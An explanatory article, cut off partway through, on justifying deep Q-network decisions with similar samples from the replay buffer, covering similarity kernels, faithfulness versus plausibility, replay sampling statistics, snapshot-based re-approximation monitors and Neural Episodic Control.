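# Explaining deep Q-networks by similar training samples, and what such explanations say about causal influence

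## What does it mean to explain a deep Q-network by similar training samples?

A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates the total future reward an agent will collect after each action it could take. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced the method in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* and trained agents to play seven Atari games from raw screen images. Nobody can tell the reason for a choice by reading the network's weights, so researchers look for other ways to explain it. A similar-sample explanation justifies an action by showing past experiences that resemble the present situation, usually drawn from the stored experiences used to train the network. How much these examples explain depends on how the network learned its estimates.

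### States, actions and Q-values

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step it observes a state (a description of its situation), takes an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state. A run from the start to a final state is called an episode. For example, an agent driving a simulated car might have three actions: brake, coast and accelerate. The state might include the car's speed and its distance to the car in front, and the reward might be −1 for each moment of delay and −100 for a collision.

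The state has to contain everything from the past that is relevant to the future, as Jaeger and Geiger explain in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). A single Atari screen is not enough because it shows where a ball is but not where it is heading. Mnih and colleagues therefore gave their network the last four frames as one input.

The agent's goal is a high return, the sum of all rewards from now to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

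$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

Here $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 three steps from now counts as $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$. Discounting biases the objective towards the near future. Jaeger and Geiger note that practitioners accept this bias because distant rewards are hard to predict and make learning noisy.

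The optimal Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest expected return the agent can achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The network, with weights $\theta$, computes an approximation $Q(s,a;\theta)$. Suppose it gives the car 8.0 for braking, 7.5 for coasting and 2.0 for accelerating, so the car brakes. The action gap is the Q-value of the chosen action minus that of the best alternative, here 0.5. When the gap is small, a slight change in the estimates could change the action.

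### The training loop

Training rests on an identity, the Bellman equation. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action in the state that follows:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible next states $s'$. Training repeats five steps that push the network's estimates towards agreement with this equation.

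1. The agent acts. Usually it takes the action with the highest Q-value, but with probability $\epsilon$ it picks one at random, so that it also tries actions it currently rates as poor.
2. The program stores the result as a transition: the state, the action, the reward, the next state, and whether the episode ended. Transitions go into the replay buffer, a store of fixed size that discards the oldest when it is full.
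3. The program draws a small batch of transitions at random from the buffer. Mnih and colleagues drew 32 at a time.
4. For each transition in the batch it computes a target, the number towards which the Q-value should move.
5. It takes a gradient step, a small change of the weights that shrinks the squared distance between Q-value and target.

The target is

$$y = r + \gamma\,(1-d)\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

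where $d$ is 1 if the episode ended and 0 otherwise. The weights $\theta^-$ belong to the target network, an older copy of the network that the program refreshes only now and then. The algorithm of 2013 used the current weights here. The version of 2015, which learned 49 Atari games, added the frozen copy so that the target would not shift with every gradient step, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts. Either way the network's own estimate of the next state goes into the number it trains towards, and the name for this is bootstrapping.

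The temporal-difference error is the gap between target and Q-value:

$$\delta = y - Q(s,a;\theta)$$

Say the car braked, lost one point for the delay, and the episode went on. The target network gives the three actions in the next state the values 10, 8 and 4. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the target is $y = -1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$. If the current Q-value for braking is 6.5, then $\delta = 8 - 6.5 = 1.5$. In its plainest form the gradient step is

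$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a;\theta)$$

with $\alpha$ a small step size. The error is positive, so the step raises the Q-value of braking in that state. (It also shifts Q-values in other states, since all of them share the same weights.)

Mnih and colleagues trained the network on randomly drawn past transitions, rather than on each one as it happened, for several reasons. Each transition can be used in many updates. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, and random draws break up that correlation. The buffer also mixes the behaviour of many past versions of the agent, which weakens a feedback loop. Without this mixing, an agent that currently favours moving left would train almost entirely on what happens on the left.

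A stored transition is therefore an odd thing to cite as a precedent. In ordinary supervised learning, a training image of a cat always keeps the label "cat", but a transition has no fixed label for the value of its action. As Jaeger and Geiger point out, the program recomputes the target each time it reuses the sample. Suppose it draws the braking transition again much later, when the target network's best value for the next state has dropped to 6 and the Q-value for braking is 7. The target is now $-1 + 5.4 = 4.4$ and the error is $-2.6$, so the transition now lowers the value of braking, although it raised it earlier.

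The recorded action may not reflect the network's preferences either. Mnih and colleagues lowered $\epsilon$ from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and kept it there, so even late in training about one action in ten was random. They also trained for ten million frames but kept only the latest million in the buffer, so by the end most of the experience that had shaped the network was no longer available to use in an explanation.

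### The everyday form of the explanation

A similar-sample explanation of a decision to brake is roughly "I brake here because I braked in these five earlier situations." Finding those situations requires a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The kernel compares the query, which is the state and action to be explained, with each stored transition. A common kernel is $\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2)$, which gives 1 to identical inputs and about 0.37 to inputs at distance 1. The viewer sees the five transitions with the highest scores, perhaps with the rewards that followed. The explanation depends heavily on which features the kernel compares.

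*Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier, 2020) describes the usual form of this old pattern of explanation: a known case similar to this one had a certain outcome, so this one probably will too. For a program that predicts by looking up its nearest neighbours, this describes the actual calculation. For any other model, Hüllermeier observes, the neighbours are a surrogate that tends to agree with the model because most learning methods treat similar inputs similarly, though not always.

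An ordinary deep Q-network falls on the surrogate side. When the car brakes, the network has computed three Q-values from the current state without using the replay buffer. An engineer could delete the buffer after training and the car would drive exactly as before. Earlier situations affect the car's decisions only through the network's weights, so the "because" in the sentence about the five earlier situations needs some explanation.

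### Resemblance, treatment and cause

Someone who offers that sentence could be claiming any of the following:

- The six situations look alike.
- The network treats them alike.
- The five earlier experiences caused the present decision.

One can check whether two situations are similar by comparing them, without examining the network. A person can do this by eye if the display shows everything the state contains. A single frame from each game may not be enough, because the frames can match perfectly while the balls move in opposite directions. Defining similarity is less simple than it sounds, though. Hüllermeier warns that a default measure, such as the straight-line distance between two lists of features, is typically not meaningful, because features differ in importance and interact.

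Showing that the network treats the situations alike requires running it and, at a minimum, comparing its Q-values for every action in all six states. Suppose the query has the gap of 0.5 from above, while in an earlier state braking had a Q-value of 8.0 and the best alternative 3.0. The network brakes in both states, but only in the query did it come close to coasting. Even matching Q-values don't settle the question, since the network can arrive at the same value in different ways. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of explanations that use real training data, gives the example of two objects that are both red and round. A person may think the colour matters while the model responds to the shape. Stronger evidence would come from changing the same feature in both states, such as the distance to the car in front, and checking that the Q-values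 change in the same way. Situations that look different to a person can also look the same to the network. Mnih and colleagues turned every positive reward into 1 during training, so the network received the same signal for a small prize as for a large one.

A training sample has causal influence to the extent that a Q-value or decision would have been different if the sample had been absent or altered. The direct test is to retrain the network without the five transitions, with everything else held fixed as far as possible, and compare the results. A lower Q-value for the chosen action changes the decision only if the drop is large enough to close the action gap. If retraining lowers the Q-value of braking from 8.0 to 7.7 and leaves the others unchanged, the five transitions influenced that value, but the car still brakes because coasting has a Q-value of only 7.5.

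None of these claims guarantees the next. Poché and colleagues treat similar examples and influential instances (the training samples with the highest impact on the model) as separate kinds of explanation. The two can differ greatly. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) traced a simulated driving agent's decision to steer left and brake to a single earlier run in which it had driven straight with the throttle on and left the road. A search for similar braking episodes would have missed that run. This agent kept its Q-values in a table, not a neural network.

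### Why people want precedents

People often reason from past cases. Poché and colleagues give the example of someone who starts a new video game and draws on similar games they have played. Case-based reasoning, the branch of artificial intelligence that builds on this habit, retrieves the most similar past case, reuses its solution, revises it where it does not fit, and retains the result for later. It is popular in medicine and other fields where a system must justify its output. Poché and colleagues also report user studies in which people generally found similar examples more convincing than other forms of explanation.

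Another advantage of examples is that they show transitions that actually occurred, whereas a generated image can look wrong or depict something that could never occur. Examples also give some information about reliability. Hüllermeier argues that neighbours which all share one outcome increase trust in a prediction, while a mixed set is a warning. For example, an engineer would want to know if the car accelerated in two of the five retrieved situations and hit something in one of them.

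A short list of examples is also selective, as human explanations tend to be. Blakeman and Mareschal (2022) built on this trait in *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*. They used their agent's memory of past episodes to pick out and recount only the key decisions in a long sequence of actions.

The better-known alternative is a saliency map, or heat-map, which colours the regions of an image that supposedly mattered most, such as the brake lights of the car in front. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes a taxonomy by Milani and colleagues that puts methods that identify important features in one group and methods that show the past experiences behind a behaviour in another. A heat-map covers only the present state, so it doesn't show where the response to brake lights came from. Five earlier situations point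 to a history, but the viewer has to guess which shared feature mattered. Researchers have questioned whether saliency maps capture what goes on inside a network, and Poché and colleagues think the same doubt applies to the feature spaces used to measure similarity.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

That people find precedents convincing is a fact about people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on language-processing systems whose vocabulary has spread well beyond them, separate two properties. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces a person, whether or not it is faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects how the model actually reached its output. (Poché and colleagues also call real examples "plausible", but they mean that the data are realistic.)

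An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the explanation that comes with it for the model's real reasoning. Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not test whether it is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Measuring whether people perform better with the explanation does not test this either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and their results would improve, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

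They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so it will always fail on some input, and it is more useful to establish where a method is faithful enough. Retrieved samples might be a good guide to the car's behaviour on an open road but a poor one at junctions. Faithfulness is hard to measure because there is no record of the model's true reasoning to compare against. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers use proxies instead, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

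An explanation method explains nothing about a model if its output stays the same when someone randomises the model's weights. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses this finding from 2018 to argue that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. This test easily exposes the failure of a kernel that compares raw screen images and ignores the network. Given the same query and buffer, the kernel returns the same five braking episodes for a fully trained network and for one with random weights. The episodes may closely resemble the present situation, and a viewer may well find them convincing, but they carry no information about how this network arrived at its Q-values.

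## How are similar samples found in the replay buffer?

A program can find similar samples by turning every stored state into a list of numbers and returning the transitions whose lists are closest to the query state's. This involves several choices, and different choices can return different samples to explain the same decision.

1. Fix the candidate pool. This is usually every transition left in the replay buffer when training ends.
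2. Map each state $s$ to a vector $\phi(s)$, which may hold pixels, activations from inside the network, or gradients.
3. Choose a distance or a kernel to compare two vectors.
4. Decide whether to keep only transitions whose recorded action matches the action in the query.
5. Rank the remaining transitions and return the $k$ closest, where $k$ is often about five.
6. Display them, ideally with everything the state contains, the action, the reward and the next state.

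The simplest search compares the query with every candidate. Poché and colleagues warn that this is too slow for large datasets, though faster search techniques exist. Comparing a query with a million states of 512 numbers each takes about half a billion subtractions, which a modern computer can manage. If the vectors come from the network, the program has to compute them with the final weights, because activations saved during training came from earlier versions of it.

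### Pixels, activations and gradients

The obvious vector, the image itself, works badly in the Atari game Amidar, where a player walks along the lines of a board and avoids enemies. Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021) explain in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that when two screens differ only in the player's position, the pixel distance between them is the same whether the player has moved a short way or right across the board, as long as the two positions don't overlap.

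Two screens that differ by only a few pixels can also require opposite actions. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that must surface for air, and a few pixels show whether it has picked up a diver. Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) point out in *Graying the black box* that surfacing with a diver refills the air, while the player loses a life by surfacing without one.

Most methods use activations instead, usually those of the last hidden layer. In the usual Atari network, this layer has 512 units, and each Q-value is a weighted sum of their outputs plus a constant, so two states with identical activations have identical Q-values. Poché and colleagues trace the idea of measuring distance in this layer to Caruana and colleagues, who proposed it for neural networks in general. Other methods weight the input features by how much the network relies on them, or compare the saliency maps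 of two inputs. Poché and colleagues consider it unclear whether any one approach is best.

The third option is the gradient $\nabla_\theta Q(s,a;\theta)$, which has one entry for every weight in the network. The gradient kernel is the dot product of two such vectors, and it measures how far a training step on one input moves the output at the other. Unlike pixels and activations, the gradient depends on the action as well as the state. It also takes a lot of memory to store. An Atari network of the size used in 2015 has over a million weights, so the gradients for a million transitions would contain more than a trillion numbers.

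### Three ways to pick a neighbour

The most common distance is Euclidean, the straight-line distance between two vectors:

$$d(s,s') = \lVert \phi(s)-\phi(s')\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \big(\phi_i(s)-\phi_i(s')\big)^2}$$

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(s,s') = \frac{\phi(s)\cdot\phi(s')}{\lVert\phi(s)\rVert_2\,\lVert\phi(s')\rVert_2}$$

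A radial basis kernel is the exponential kernel from the previous section with an adjustable width $\ell$, which sets how quickly the score falls with distance:

$$k(s,s') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi(s)-\phi(s')\rVert_2^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Suppose the simulated car's state consists of its speed in metres per second, its distance in metres to the car in front, and an indicator that is 1 if that car's brake lights are on. Suppose too that the last hidden layer has only two units and that the buffer holds three candidates, A, B and C.

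| | Speed, distance, lights | Activations | Raw distance | Activation distance | Cosine of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 20, 30, 1 | (2, 2) | | | |
| A | 20, 31, 0 | (0, 1) | 1.4 | 2.2 | 0.71 |
| B | 17, 26, 1 | (3, 2) | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| C | 10, 20, 1 | (1, 1) | 14.1 | 1.4 | 1.00 |

Each measure gives a different nearest neighbour. Raw distance gives A, where the brake lights are off, because a difference in the lights adds no more to the distance than one metre of road. Euclidean distance between activations gives B. Cosine similarity gives C, whose activations point in the same direction as the query's but are half as large. An engineer who shows the nearest sample could therefore present any of the three as the precedent.

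The radial basis kernel always ranks candidates in the same order as Euclidean distance, so it also selects B, but its scores depend on the width $\ell$. With $\ell = 1$, B scores 0.61 and A scores 0.08. With $\ell = 10$, B scores 0.995 and A scores 0.975. Labeling A "97.5% similar" would reflect little more than the engineer's choice of width.

If the car braked in both states, the output weights for braking contribute the dot product of the states' activations to the gradient kernel. This product is 10 for the query and B, but only 8 for the query with itself. Two states can therefore score high without being close, because larger activations also raise the score.

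The same search can control an agent directly. *Dejavu* (2025), a paper on robot control, includes a baseline that finds the nearest stored step by cosine similarity and executes its recorded action. In this baseline, the neighbour determines the action, unlike in an ordinary deep Q-network.

### Samples the buffer no longer holds

No similarity measure can retrieve a transition that the buffer has discarded. The 2015 version of the algorithm discarded even more of the agent's experience than the original did. According to *Paper 35* (2020), a blog's notes on the 2015 version, training ran for 50 million frames with a buffer of one million, so the final buffer held about 2% of the agent's experience. If the car learned to be cautious at wet junctions from crashes early in training, the buffer has probably discarded those crashes, and the search will return later episodes in which the car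 already drove carefully.

The remaining samples come from many versions of the agent. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* that with one gradient step for every four actions, the oldest transitions in a full buffer of a million date from 250,000 gradient steps earlier. An explanation such as "I braked in these earlier situations" may then refer to a decision by a much older network or, where the action was random exploration, to no decision at all. An engineer can run the final network on each retrieved state to see whether it would still brake there.

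The simplest remedy for lost samples is to save every transition to a separate archive during training and search that archive. Irfan and colleagues kept such a log for their table-based driving agent. A larger replay buffer would also keep more candidates, but it changes the data the network trains on. When Fedus and colleagues made the buffer ten times larger, the scores of a plain deep Q-network improved by only 0.1%, while those of Rainbow, a later agent with several additions, improved by 28.7%. Even with equal scores, a network trained with a larger buffer may make different decisions.

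*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) avoids stored samples altogether. In games with discrete states, it searches outwards from the present state for the connected region in which the agent keeps choosing the same action. The result doesn't depend on what a buffer contains, but it describes only the finished policy, not the experiences that produced it.

### Samples the network rarely or never used

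A transition in the buffer may not have been used in training. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) note in *Prioritized Experience Replay* that the standard algorithm draws 32 transitions for every four that enter, so it uses each one eight times on average before discarding it. With uniform random draws, the number of uses roughly follows a Poisson distribution, so about 4% of transitions are drawn three times or fewer and about 3% are drawn fourteen times or more.

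Recent transitions have had less time to come up. One that has spent a fraction $f$ of its stay in the buffer has an expected count of $8f$, and the chance that the program has never drawn it is $e^{-8f}$. The average over a full buffer is

$$\int_0^1 e^{-8f}\,df = \frac{1-e^{-8}}{8} \approx 0.125$$

When training stops, about one in eight transitions in the buffer has never contributed to a gradient step. The search can still return any of them as the closest match to the query.

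Schaul and colleagues found that some transitions left the buffer without ever being used, and many more waited a long time for their first draw. In *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling*, Fujita (2025) ran a simulation of 100 steps a thousand times, with a buffer of 20 and batches of four. In some runs, the program drew a transition more than ten times and never drew others. Fujita's alternative, which shuffles the buffer positions and works through them in the shuffled order, drew no transition more than six times in the same simulation. Most popular code libraries still draw at random with replacement, so an engineer who wants to know how often the network trained on a sample needs to store a counter with it.

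Prioritised experience replay, the method Schaul and colleagues introduced, makes the counts uneven on purpose. It draws more often the transitions with large temporal-difference errors, on the reasoning that the network has most to learn from them. The probability of drawing transition $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps every probability above zero, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the preference. With $\alpha = 0$ the draws are uniform. With $\alpha = 0.6$, one of the values they used, a transition whose error is 100 times larger has about 16 times the chance of being drawn. New transitions start at the highest priority so that nearly all of them get used at least once. A transition with a small error on its first draw may then wait so long for another that the buffer discards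 it first.

The number of draws is still an imperfect guide to a sample's effect, because the method corrects for uneven sampling by multiplying each update by a weight that is smaller for transitions it draws often. By the end of training the correction is complete, so the transition with 16 times the chance of a draw gets one-sixteenth of the weight each time. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the formula to adapt replay to language models.

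Priorities can themselves serve as an explanation. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025), which concerns agents that attack computer networks, shows users the high-priority transitions, such as an agent's early success in stealing credentials, and describes them as the most influential for learning. This may well help users follow training, but it explains a single decision poorly because the ranking doesn't depend on the query. Schaul and colleagues also warn that temporal-difference error can be a poor measure of how much there is to learn from a transition when rewards are noisy. An unpredictable reward keeps producing large errors even after the network has learned its average value.

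### Repeated scenes and missing alternatives

Consecutive states are nearly identical, so the five closest samples are often near-copies of one another. If the car stores ten states per second, all five may come from the same half-second of one approach to a junction. The list then makes a single case look like five separate cases that agree.

*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) uses a partial remedy, which is to exclude frames from the query's own episode. To examine what a robot's learned representation encodes, it retrieves the five nearest frames for each of 20 queries from a cube-lifting task. It also standardises the distance by rescaling each feature by its spread, so that features with large numbers don't dominate. With the paper's own method, the neighbours matched the positions of the gripper and the cube but mostly came from different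 scenes. With DreamerV3, an established agent that learns a model of its surroundings, the neighbours often shared the query's scene even when the gripper and cube were arranged differently. All five neighbours could still come from a single other episode, which a limit of one sample per episode would prevent.

The action filter in step 4 leaves out the actions the agent rejected, which an explanation of its choice also has to cover. A search limited to braking can never return a case in which the car accelerated and crashed. In the experiments of Irfan and colleagues, earlier attempts at the rejected action in the same state made up 29 of the 46 groups of experiences that explained a decision. The filter does make sense for predicting what usually happens after braking. *Zero-shot World Models via Search in Memory* (2025) offers such a filter when it retrieves similar transitions from a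 replay buffer to predict the next state.

Dropping the filter doesn't fully solve this, since a single crash can easily rank below hundreds of uneventful stops. Searching separately for each action gives a fairer picture. The viewer would see the nearest cases of braking, coasting and accelerating side by side, with the rewards that followed each.

### Neighbouring activations in Atari agents

Researchers studied neighbouring activations in deep Q-networks well before they used them to justify single decisions. The 2015 paper on Atari games applied t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data as a flat map and tries to keep close points together, to the network's activations. Zahavy and colleagues developed this into a tool for studying an agent's whole strategy. They let a trained network play, recorded the 512 activations of its last hidden layer in 120,000 game states, and mapped them with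 t-SNE. Clicking on a point showed the game image and a saliency map for that state. They coloured the points by features such as the ball's position or the remaining oxygen, and worked out by hand what the states in each cluster had in common.

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy a wall of bricks, some clusters contained states in which the agent was digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall, and others contained states after the tunnel was open. One cluster contained states in which a bug had let the ball through before the tunnel was complete. The network gave these states the same high values as those with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had learned from the dynamics of the game as well as from the pixels.

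The Seaquest map shows how clusters can mislead. States with a diver on board formed separate clusters, so the network clearly detected the diver. Yet having a diver did not raise the network's value estimates, and the agent sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies. It never collected more than two, although the game gives a rescue bonus only for six. A viewer who saw a cluster of states with collected divers could easily conclude, wrongly, that the agent had learned to rescue them.

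These maps also contain no training samples in the strict sense, because the states came from a run of the finished network. Neighbouring states therefore show which situations the network represents similarly, but not what produced that representation.

### Distance as a warning of unfamiliar input

The search returns $k$ samples even when nothing in the buffer is close. A display of five precedents can hide this, but the distance itself is useful information. Druce and colleagues made it the basis of a warning. Their distance to the nearest training sample is

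$$\mathrm{DNTS}(s) = \min_{s^* \in \mathcal{S}} \lVert F(s^*) - F(s)\rVert_2^2$$

where $F$ gives the activations of the network's second-to-last layer and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states in the training buffer. In the example above, B is the nearest sample and the value is 1. The number means little by itself. An engineer has to compare it with the distances that are normal for familiar states.

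They wanted a warning because their Amidar agent coped badly with small changes. It appeared to use clever tactics, such as hiding until enemies had passed. But when they removed a single enemy, which should make the game easier, its average score fell significantly, and removing more enemies lowered it further. They concluded that the agent had been using the enemies' positions as a signal for what to do and had not learned a robust strategy.

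The interface plotted the distance against the gap between the reward the network predicted and the reward the agent later collected. It helps to see both together because accurate predictions close to the training data may only reflect memorised situations. The program had to play the episode to its end to calculate the reward gap, so this version could not give live warnings. The interface also explained the plot in words and showed how the agent would fare if someone moved the player or added a line to the board.

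Eighteen people took part in the evaluation, some using this interface and others a plain one. On a five-point scale, the group with explanations rated the system's acceptability at 4.02 on average, compared with 2.67 for the other group (p = .03). Average trust ratings were 3.32 and 2.6 (p = .058). The abstract claims a significant increase in both, but the trust result misses the usual threshold of .05, and its p-value matches the reported statistics only for a one-sided test. The group with explanations was only slightly better at predicting how the agents would perform. It had also received about 15 minutes of training, compared with less than five for the other group. Because the interface combined several kinds of information, the results don't show what the distance contributed.

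The idea behind the warning still holds despite these weaknesses, because it assumes only that the network makes more mistakes in states far from its training data, not that any sample caused a decision. It doesn't matter how often, if ever, the nearest sample was drawn, or what would happen if someone removed it and trained the network again. An engineer can test the warning by recording distances and errors over many new episodes and checking whether they rise together. Druce and colleagues measured people's opinions and predictions instead, so it has yet to be shown that their agent's errors rise with distance.

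A state the network learned thoroughly long ago may look unfamiliar because the replay buffer has overwritten every similar transition, which leads to a false alarm. A missed warning is more dangerous. If training never required the network to distinguish a fallen motorcyclist from a patch of shadow, it may give both almost the same activations. The distance to the nearest training sample would then be small, and no warning would appear.

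## Can similar samples be part of the calculation itself?

In the searches described so far, the network picks an action and a separate program then looks for matching samples. An engineer can give samples a larger role by fitting a second model that reproduces the network's Q-values from a small set of stored samples, or by building the network so that it needs stored samples to calculate a Q-value. Deleting samples from the network's own memory can change the car's next action, while deleting the second model's samples doesn't affect how the car drives.

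### A kernel model beside the network

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Monitor for Snapshot Recording*, Dao, Mishra and Lee (2018) fitted a second model, a monitor, alongside a double deep Q-network. This variant of the deep Q-network picks the best next action with the current network and estimates its value with the target network. The monitor selects a small number of the agent's experiences, called snapshots, and predicts the network's Q-values from them.

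The monitor reads the network's activations $p$ just before the layer that produces the Q-values. It also turns each action into a short vector $a$, such as (−1, 0) for left, (1, 0) for right and (0, 1) for up. The similarity of two state-action pairs is the product of two radial basis kernels:

$$k(x,x_i) = k_s(p,p_i)\; k_a(a,a_i)$$

The product is high only if both factors are high, so it works as a soft version of the action filter. Suppose two states have a feature similarity of 0.9, and the action kernel is $\exp(-\lVert a-a'\rVert^2)$. If the actions match, the score stays at 0.9. It falls to 0.12 if one action is left and the other is up, and to 0.016 if one is left and the other is right.

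The monitor's prediction is a weighted sum over the snapshots:

$$\hat{Q}(x) = \sum_i w_i\, k(x,x_i)$$

A method called sparse Bayesian learning chooses both the snapshots and their weights. It assumes at the outset that every weight is probably close to zero, and a parameter $\alpha_i$ sets how strongly it holds weight $i$ there. An infinite $\alpha_i$ makes the weight exactly zero and removes the sample from the model. For each candidate the algorithm computes $s_i$, its overlap with the samples already in the model, and $q_i$, which reflects how well it matches what the other samples fail to explain. It keeps the candidate if $q_i^2 > s_i$ and then sets

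$$\alpha_i = \frac{s_i^2}{q_i^2 - s_i}$$

With $s_i = 2$ and $q_i = 3$, the sample stays and $\alpha_i$ is about 0.57. With $q_i = 1$, it goes.

The program then checks whether the fit is good enough to record. It accepts the snapshots only if

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(\hat{Q}_i-Q_i)^2} \;<\; \tau\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(\bar{Q}-Q_i)^2}$$

where $Q_i$ is the network's Q-value and $\bar{Q}$ is the average. The right-hand side is a fraction $\tau$ of the error that someone would make by always guessing the average. Dao and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.5 for a maze and 0.1 for two Atari games. Squaring both sides shows that an accepted Atari fit leaves less than 1% of the variance in the Q-values unexplained, and an accepted maze fit less than 25%.

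Even the stricter rule doesn't guarantee that the monitor and the network rank the same action highest. If the Q-values have a standard deviation of 5, a fit with a typical error just under 0.5 still passes. The car's action gap between braking and coasting was 0.5, so such a monitor could rank coasting above braking in a state where the network brakes.

The program permanently stores each accepted snapshot's image, its action, and the mean and variance of its weight, so the snapshot remains after the replay buffer, which held 50,000 transitions in these experiments, discards the original experience. If a new snapshot has a similarity above 0.99 to a stored one, the program updates the stored snapshot's weight instead of adding the new one. This keeps out the near-identical frames that can fill a list of nearest neighbours.

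### Snapshots from a maze and two Atari games

The agent saw the maze, a grid of eight by eight blocks, as an image. It lost one point for each move and five for hitting a wall or obstacle, and gained 30 for reaching the goal. Early in training, some of the active snapshots (those with weights not near zero) had negative weights. By the end, all the active snapshots had positive weights, which increased along the path to the goal. Dao and colleagues attribute the change to the replay buffer, which by then held mostly successful moves. Weights were low on the right side of the maze, where the agent had explored less. When they started the agent from an unfamiliar position, it took a longer route than necessary, and the monitor displayed the three most similar snapshots for each decision.

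In Pong, the monitor had collected 764 snapshots by the end of training, and 221 of them were active. After 300,000 training iterations, the snapshots with the largest weights showed moments just before the agent lost a point. After 1.5 million, they showed it catching the ball at close range, and after 1.9 million, they included positions with the ball far away. At one moment in a game with the trained agent, the three closest snapshots all showed the same winning shot, which fits an agent that beats its opponent by repeating one trick.

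MsPacman, where the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts, produced 993 snapshots, of which 236 were active. Among the snapshots with the largest weights late in training, one showed the agent moving towards a ghost and had a negative weight. But two others had positive weights even though the agent was heading for food with a ghost nearby. Dao and colleagues concluded that the agent valued food too highly relative to survival, and called this the key reason it could not reach human level. They suggested that an imbalance between positive and negative rewards in the replay buffer might be the cause.

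They did not test this suggestion. Testing it would mean changing the mix of experiences in the buffer, training the agent again, and checking whether it still ran towards ghosts. The snapshots can't show whether the mix caused this preference, because an agent could learn the same preference from a balanced buffer, for instance if its features didn't distinguish dangerous ghosts from harmless ones.

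### What a snapshot's weight measures

Dao and colleagues describe the weights as a measure of how strongly a snapshot affects the environment or the development of the policy. But a weight is a coefficient in the monitor's formula. It depends on which other snapshots are included, and even its sign can be misleading.

Suppose the monitor holds two snapshots whose kernel score with each other is 0.8, and the network's Q-values for them are 10 and 4. To reproduce both values exactly, the weights must satisfy

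$$w_1 + 0.8\,w_2 = 10, \qquad 0.8\,w_1 + w_2 = 4$$

The solution is $w_1 \approx 18.9$ and $w_2 \approx -11.1$. The second snapshot has a large negative weight even though the network gives its action a positive value, because the first snapshot would otherwise push the prediction at the second far too high. The Bayesian method shrinks such weights, but the same effect can occur. In MsPacman, the agent earns points for eating dots and loses a life, not points, when a ghost catches it. Because the score never falls, true Q-values can't be negative, and a negative weight may well be a correction of this kind. A viewer who reads it as "the agent considers this move harmful" could be wrong.

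The weights also reveal little about training. The monitor fits the network's current Q-values, so it can give a large weight to a transition that the network never trained on. It can also give zero weight to a collision that changed the car's behaviour early in training, if other samples now predict the collision's Q-value well enough.

*Snapshot-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dao, 2022), a dissertation that develops the monitor further, classifies it as a re-approximation, a method that imitates a network with a simpler model without changing the network. The dissertation also uses snapshots in training. The monitor tags relevant experiences in the replay buffer, and the program guarantees them a certain share of the training batches. Tagged experiences then affect the network because it trains on them more often. Measuring the effect of any one of them would still require comparing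 this training with training that left it out.

### A memory inside the network

In *Neural Episodic Control*, Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017) built an agent that needs its stored experiences to calculate a Q-value. They wanted it to learn faster, not to explain its decisions. An ordinary deep Q-network needs many small gradient steps before a success affects its behaviour, but a memory can record the success at once.

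The agent passes the screen through the same kind of image-processing network that an ordinary deep Q-network uses, and the result is a vector $h$, called a key. Each action has its own memory of up to 500,000 entries. An entry consists of the key $h_i$ of an earlier state and a value $v_i$, an estimate of the return after taking that action there. To calculate a Q-value, the agent finds the 50 nearest keys in the action's memory and averages their values, with more weight on closer keys:

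$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{k(h,h_i)}{\sum_j k(h,h_j)}, \qquad k(h,h_i) = \frac{1}{\lVert h-h_i\rVert_2^2+\delta}$$

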